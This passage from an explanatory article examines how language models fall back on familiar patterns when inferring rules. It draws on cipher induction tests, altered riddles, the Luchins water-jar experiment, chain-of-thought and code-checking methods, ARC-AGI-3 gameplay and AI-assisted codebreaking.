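Without a cipher, the models often recognised the language and answered from memory. Given 16 pairs of sentences, three models could name between 59% and 80% of the 195 languages. Shuffling the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences hardly changed the models' answers about grammar, and the models still quoted sentence pairs as evidence. For example, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, claimed to find a translation of the English word "issues" in a line from a recipe.

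Zhang and colleagues therefore enciphered the text. They first rearranged the letters within each language's own alphabet, but this left clues because most languages written in Latin script have a distinctive set of accented letters. Qwen3.6 still named three to nine languages per run, citing the accents. This is a sensible use of evidence, not pattern overfitting, and it may also explain why GPT-5.1 recognised Polish, whose enciphered text still contained letters such as ł and ń. When the researchers used a cipher that also disguised the accents, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 almost never identified a language.

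The two models now started to rely on the translations, but used them incorrectly. In Hausa, "three months" is "watanni uku", literally "months three". Qwen3.6 matched the enciphered phrase word by word to "three months" and used the English order, so it answered that numbers come before nouns.

To test whether the effect was specific to English, the researchers kept the enciphered text the same and replaced the English translations with translations into 14 other languages in turn. When the translations were in Japanese, which puts the verb last, Gemma 4 wrongly judged 74% of the enciphered languages that do not put the verb last to be verb-final, compared with 15% when it had no translations. Across all the questions and translation languages, adding translations made Gemma 4 about 20 percentage points more likely to give the answer that was true of the translation language, and Qwen3.6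 about 14 points more likely. Neither model became more likely to give the answer that was true of the enciphered language.

This is the strongest evidence outside ciphers and arithmetic, because the wrong answers changed when the researchers changed the familiar grammar. It also complicates the explanation based on training. English is far more common in training text than Welsh or Swahili, yet with nearly every translation language, the answers shifted toward that language's grammar. The known language in the prompt mattered most, so a familiar template can evidently come from the prompt as well as from training.

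English translations also made the models look better than they were. The enciphered language has the same answer as English on 62% of the questions, so a model that copies English grammar will often be right. The overlap with Japanese is 50%.

### Are people any steadier?

Li and colleagues claim that people infer rules more stably than language models do. They base this on earlier human data for the list problems and did not test people on ciphers. The list problems are not a good test of pattern overfitting, because no single well-known rule competes with most of the rules in them. People could consistently recognise a sorted list and still try to explain "chiro" as a shift, because anyone who knows only one cipher probably knows Caesar's.

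The consistency score is also hard to measure in people, because someone who has solved a problem will remember the rule when the problem comes back with wrong examples. Comparing different people avoids this, but then some of the inconsistency will come from differences in ability.

A much older experiment shows that people can also persist with a familiar method. In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out a given amount of water with three jars. One group first solved five practice problems, all by filling jar B, then pouring out enough to fill jar A once and jar C twice. The later problems had a shorter solution, and one of them could not be solved with the practised method.

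| Type of problem | A | B | C | Amount needed | B − A − 2C | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Either method works | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| Practised method fails | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

On the first two problems that allowed either method, 83% of the practised group used the long one. On the problem where the long method fails, 64% did not find a solution, although one subtraction solves it. On two later problems that again allowed either method, 79% used the long one. In a control group without the practice, fewer than 1% used the long method, and 5% failed to solve the problem where it doesn't work.

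Using the long method where it works is inefficient but not wrong, so the 83% is not evidence of pattern overfitting. The exceptional problem is a closer parallel, since the familiar method gives 42 when the answer is 25. But the 64% includes everyone who found no solution, and someone who notices that the method fails and gives up has not made the same mistake as a model that proposes a shift of 21. The experiment does show that five practice problems are enough to stop most people from seeing an easy answer. As with the translations, the influence came from what people had just seen, not from years of exposure.

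Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, compared people and models directly. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

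Nine models answered each question ten times without extended reasoning. The researchers also gave the models the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to complete it, to see how many riddles they knew almost word for word.

| | Riddles | Plain versions | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
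| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

Models did better on the riddles, and people did better on the plain versions. The models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the plain versions. They looked for a trick in about half of their answers to the plain versions, compared with 11.6% of people's answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did especially badly on the plain versions, although it had scored 77% on *BrainBench* without extended reasoning. A habit of looking for tricks would help a model on ordinary-looking questions that contain one, but hurt it on riddle-like questions that don't.

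Of the models' errors on the plain versions, 90.8% involved looking for a trick. This doesn't quite meet the standard of evidence, because the researchers recorded how the models reasoned, not whether they gave the original riddle's answer, and a model looking for a trick could invent a new one. The researchers also accepted some recalled answers as correct, since a horse named Sunday can leave town on a Monday.

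The recall test is better evidence that the original riddles were responsible. The better a model could complete a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the plain version. The three models that recalled the fewest riddles also did better on the plain versions than every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but still solved 86% of the plain versions, so a model can know the familiar answer without always giving it.

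Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models failed to check whether the question needed a trick. This is their reply to the defence that expecting a trick is rational because most questions worded like riddles contain one. The same reply applies to the model that kept its shift in the Atbash case.

People also had a default, but it was to take questions literally. This was right for the plain versions but misled them on the real riddles, where literal reasoning accounted for 57.6% of their errors. The setting may also have helped people with the plain versions. Each person answered three riddles and three plain questions in random order, so they could have noticed that some questions had no trick, while the models saw every question on its own.

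## Do longer reasoning, running code or further training remove the failure?

In the cipher test, longer reasoning helped mainly with the cipher the models had already learned well, although it should help a model that never checks its first answer.

### Writing out the reasoning

Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same cipher problems with and without a chain of thought. These are the results without noise.

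| Model | Cipher | Direct output | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Caesar | 68.3% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | Atbash | 48.0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Keyboard | 4.7% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Caesar | 50.0% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Atbash | 21.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Keyboard | 25.0% | 13.5% |

Both models did much better on Caesar. On Atbash, GPT-4o lost 21 points, about three times the standard error, while DeepSeek-V3 gained 10, which could be chance. The gap between the two ciphers grew from 20 points to 57 for GPT-4o and from 28 to 53 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's success rate on the keyboard cipher fell by nearly half. When one example in ten was noisy, the rate fell by an even larger share, from 15.7% to 5%.

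Putting a hypothesis into words may favour rules that have a well-known name. When the model answers directly, it outputs the code without having to name the cipher. When it reasons first, it describes the pattern in words, and "Caesar cipher" is probably the most common description of text like this. That description may then steer the rest of the answer.

It is less clear that the name itself causes the failure. Atbash has a name too, and DeepSeek-V3 did no worse on it with a chain of thought. The method may be the cause instead, because a model that starts by measuring how far each letter has moved is looking for a shift, whether or not it mentions Caesar. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking the model to list every letter replacement before it describes the rule. Swapped pairs such as i and r would be easier to notice there than in a list of distances.

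Written reasoning isn't harmful in general, since neither model solved any of the arithmetic problems without it.

### Invented rules in familiar games

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a similar difference between familiar and unfamiliar rules. They showed models records of play from altered versions of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game, and asked for the rules. Some rules were close to the standard ones, and others were invented, such as one that lets a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

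Most models identified the standard rules more than 90% of the time. On one of the invented chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. However, three of the four reasoning models, including a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, were much smaller than the models they were compared with, so the difference may be due as much to size as to reasoning. GPT-4o, which was one of the models tested, also judged whether each proposed rule matched the true one.

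Jin and colleagues found that in every game, the three small reasoning models most often went wrong by doing arithmetic where it made no sense, such as treating card suits as numbers. This accounted for 40% to 61% of their failures. It resembles measuring shifts in an Atbash problem, because the models apply a well-practised method instead of looking more closely at the examples. But it isn't necessarily pattern overfitting, as the paper doesn't report whether the resulting rules were familiar ones.

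They describe how a bad start can spoil a long chain of thought with a simple equation:

new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise,

where γ is how far the model adjusts its belief at each step, and α, between −1 and 1, is how relevant its current question is to the answer. Take γ = 0.5 and ignore the noise. With α = 0.8, each step multiplies the error by 0.6, and after five steps only 8% of it remains. With α = −0.2, each step multiplies the error by 1.1, and after five steps it is 61% larger. In an Atbash problem, "how far did this letter move?" would be a question with a low α.

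The equation is only a loose analogy for ciphers, because a solver can't get from a shift to Atbash by small adjustments. Jin and colleagues also argue that error is lowest at a single length of reasoning and grows again beyond it. The equation alone doesn't imply this, because if γ is constant and α varies independently around a fixed average, the expected squared error changes in only one direction as reasoning gets longer.

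To fix this, they constrained the reasoning with a prompt that told the model to identify the relevant pieces or cards, propose rules, and then check the rules against the cases. The prompt also included worked examples without arithmetic and limited the answer to 1,000 tokens. Together, these changes raised accuracy on several invented chess and dice rules by 20% to 40%. The instruction to check is the most relevant to ciphers, since the model in the "chiro" case never tried its shift on a whole word.

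### Do models change course on their own?

A model that starts with a wrong guess could still reach the right answer if it changed its approach partway through its chain of thought. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for such changes in more than a million answers to mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. Most of the answers came from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which the researchers were training on these tasks. They used GPT-4o to label the changes.

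Only 6.3% of the answers contained a change of approach. On mathematics, the smallest model was right 14% of the time when it changed its approach and 33% of the time when it didn't. Part of this difference arises because models change their approach more often on hard problems. Comparing answers to the same problem shrank the disadvantage from 18 points to about 8.

Training made the models somewhat more accurate, but their changes of approach were no more helpful than before. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also rarely changed their answers, so small model size is probably not the only reason such changes are rare.

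Prompting the models to reconsider worked better than leaving them to reconsider on their own. When the researchers added "Wait, we need to reconsider" and asked for another answer, the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 32% to 41%. The prompt corrected about twice as many answers as it made wrong. On crossword clues, which are closer to ciphers because the solver has to work out a hidden instruction, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

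### Checking rules by running them

In earlier work, Qiu and colleagues had a model propose several rules, tested them on the examples with a program, and showed the model the failures so it could revise them. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) had models propose rules in ordinary language, turn them into Python programs and run the programs on the examples.

Li and colleagues built on this work with a method they call Sample-steered Rule Refinement. It has four steps:

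1. The method splits the ten examples into two halves. The model proposes one rule from each half and a third from all ten examples, each as a Python function.
2. A Python interpreter runs the three functions on all ten examples, and the method keeps the one that gets the most right.
3. If that function falls short of a set accuracy, the model sees examples that it got right and wrong, and writes a new one.
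4. The new function replaces the old one only if it gets more examples right. Steps 3 and 4 repeat up to three times.

The comparison below uses problems in which one example in ten is noisy. In majority voting, the model answers several times and the most common answer is used. In self-criticism, the model comments on its own rule and revises it without running any code.

| Method | GPT-4o, Atbash | GPT-4o, keyboard | DeepSeek-V3, Atbash | DeepSeek-V3, keyboard |
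|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct output | 34.7% | 3.7% | 15.3% | 15.7% |
| Chain of thought | 20% | 4% | 26% | 5% |
| Majority voting | 29% | 5% | 40% | 7% |
| Self-criticism | 23% | 5% | 19% | 8% |
| Rule Refinement, first round only | 51% | 8% | 48% | 9% |
| Rule Refinement, complete | 52% | 9% | 52% | 11% |

The first round produced nearly all of the gain on Atbash. A simple calculation suggests why. GPT-4o solved 20% of these problems with a single chain of thought. If it had three independent attempts at that rate, at least one would succeed in

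1 − 0.8³ = 49%

of the problems, close to the 51% that the first round achieved. The method may therefore not make GPT-4o's individual proposals any better. It gives the model three attempts and reliably picks out a correct one, which is easy because an Atbash program reproduces nine of the ten outputs and a shift normally reproduces none. For DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation predicts 59%, but the first round reached only 48%. Its attempts were probably not independent, because some sets of words are hard every time.

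Splitting the examples into two halves may also help, because a single wrong example always leaves one half free of errors. If three examples were wrong, a random split would leave an error-free half only one time in six. Li and colleagues report results for the method only with no wrong examples and with one, so the advantage may shrink when more examples are wrong.

Majority voting can't select the correct rule if the model proposes some wrong rule more often. Self-criticism can fail because the model that made the mistake also writes the criticism, and can repeat the mistake in it.

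The later rounds added little on Atbash because any shift the model tries gets every word wrong, so the feedback doesn't show how to improve the rule. Revision helped most when GPT-4o added numbers in base 8, where accuracy rose from 40% to 51%. In arithmetic, a partly correct rule can already get some of the sums right.

Running code also can't select a rule the model never proposes, which probably explains the low scores on the keyboard cipher. DeepSeek-V3 did better on that cipher with direct output than with the whole procedure. Li and colleagues generated every proposal with a chain of thought. Since GPT-4o did better on Atbash without a chain of thought, it might have gained more from three direct attempts checked the same way.

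Choosing the program that reproduces the most examples can select the wrong program when some examples are wrong. A program that lists the ten words and their outputs would reproduce all ten, including the wrong one, and beat the true rule, which reproduces nine.

The method's results were also inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3 solved 53 Atbash problems without noise and 52 with noise, but it solved only 37 in both conditions. Some of this variation is expected, because the method uses a higher temperature to get different proposals. DeepSeek-R1 solved 65 in each condition without any such procedure.

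### New games mistaken for old ones

Later reasoning models do almost as well on rare shifts as on common ones in tests, but in those tests they were told which shift to use. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, is a better test of rule induction because the player has to discover the rules by acting and watching what changes. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions or stated goal.

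GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then examined 160 recordings of their play. Both models repeatedly explained the new games as old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. In a game about key combinations, for example, GPT-5.5 acted as if it were playing Breakout. This meets the standard of evidence for pattern overfitting because the model named a familiar game and chose its moves accordingly.

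ARC Prize does not report how often this happened. The most common failure was instead that a model saw what an action did but didn't work out the general rule. GPT-5.5 also gave its explanations in a special mode where it was asked to describe how it understood the game, which may have encouraged comparisons.

The two models also failed differently. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, much like the model that kept its shift, while GPT-5.5 often took the task for one familiar game after another without committing to any.

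Early success can hide a wrong rule. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that cleared one level with a theory of "pushable boxes" and failed the next with it. The evidence did not clearly contradict either theory until the second level, so keeping them until then was more reasonable than keeping a shift for "chiro".

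Comparing a new game with a known one is not in itself a mistake. People did so in 37 of 144 recorded games, according to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026). *Workspace Optimization* (2026) notes that a model's expectations from video games help it finish quickly when they fit the new game. If they don't fit, each further action can reinforce a mistaken interpretation of the game.

Scores have since risen quickly. In ARC Prize's September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its reasoning between requests.

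Memory had apparently been part of the problem for earlier models too. A model that forgets why it rejected a familiar explanation may well propose it again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game that GPT-5.5 had treated as a sand simulation.

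Running code helped here as well. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, compared with 13% in the standard setup. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because they reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. They also changed how the model planned its moves, so the gain doesn't come from testing rules alone.

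GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as short logical statements in its own notation. It could hardly have scored 99.9% if it kept treating the games as Breakout or Tetris, so if it starts with that assumption, it must drop it quickly. The score doesn't show how often this happens.

Some of the progress may also come from familiarity with the benchmark. *Schema* (2026), a paper on the same program-writing system, notes that models whose training data ended before ARC-AGI-3 came out had scored at most 30% in the official basic setup.

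### Breaking a cipher and inferring one from pairs

In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers. According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

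These ciphers are in one sense much harder than the Atbash problems, because a codebreaker usually has only the enciphered text, while the models in the Atbash test saw ten examples of original text with its enciphered version. But codebreaking allows many attempts, and Church said that AI mostly brings "persistence".

The solution of an old Enigma message illustrates the difference. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of how the model chose a promising message from a website and, after trying many approaches, guessed that the text contained the place name "Rosenow" twice in a row. The model then wrote software to simulate the Enigma machine and searched for settings that fit the guess.

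GPT-6 Astra had to find the settings of a machine whose type was already known, much like finding the shift in a text known to be in a Caesar cipher. It could also detect success, because wrong settings produce gibberish and the right ones produce German. A poor first guess delays such a solver, but a model that has to write one function for ten pairs may never detect that its guess was wrong.

Schneier wrote in another post that AI is good at tasks that involve "lots of searching and testing". In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen similarly writes that the most important condition for using AI on historical problems is a clear way to prove or disprove a solution. The reported successes are weak evidence of how often models fail, since people seldom publicise ciphers they couldn't break.

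With the same time and tools, a current model would very probably solve the Atbash problems. It is unknown whether it would still tend to treat the cipher as a shift if it had to answer at once, because nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on current models. *GardenBench* (2026), which tests 16 recent models and is designed to run daily, comes close, but its sample cipher question gives the Atbash formula, f(x) = 25 − x, and asks the model to decode "HOZBVW" (the answer is "SLAYED"). The model therefore only has to apply the rule and doesn't have to infer it from examples.

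Li and colleagues spent about $250 on model access for their whole study, so repeating it would not cost much. But they released their problems in 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them, which would make a high score hard to interpret.

### What practice on ciphers would teach

Training on cipher puzzles could raise the Atbash score without improving induction, because every Atbash problem has the same answer. Suppose a model proposes Atbash in 20% of its attempts and training raises this to 90%. If it can write the program, it will then solve about 90% of the problems. It may still accept rules that contradict the examples, but this fault will rarely lower the score because its first proposal is usually right.

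The trained model might make the same mistake on an unnamed reflection such as x + y = 3 and answer with Atbash. The training would then have added a familiar template without teaching the model to check whether it fits. Similarly, training Llama 3.1 8B on the puzzle about Alice's family did little to improve its performance on a related puzzle.

Training on a wider range of ciphers might teach a model something more general. The formula y = ax + b (mod 26), which covers both the shifts and Atbash, gives every letter a different replacement whenever a has no factor in common with 26. With 12 such values of a and 26 values of b, there are 312 rules. For example, a = 3 and b = 0 turns "chiro" into "gvyzq". Researchers could train a model on half of the values of a and test it on the other half. Success would show that the model had learned more than a list of rules, though perhaps only how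 to solve this formula. Researchers could also test the model on the keyboard cipher, which the formula does not cover.

The choice of reward may matter as much as the variety of the training. If a model is rewarded whenever its final program is correct, it earns the same reward for recognising a common cipher as for working out the rule. In the experiments by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, rewarding correct answers made small models more accurate but did not make their changes of approach more useful. Training could include examples that look like a familiar cipher at first but contradict it a few letters later, so that a model has to give up its first idea to earn the reward.
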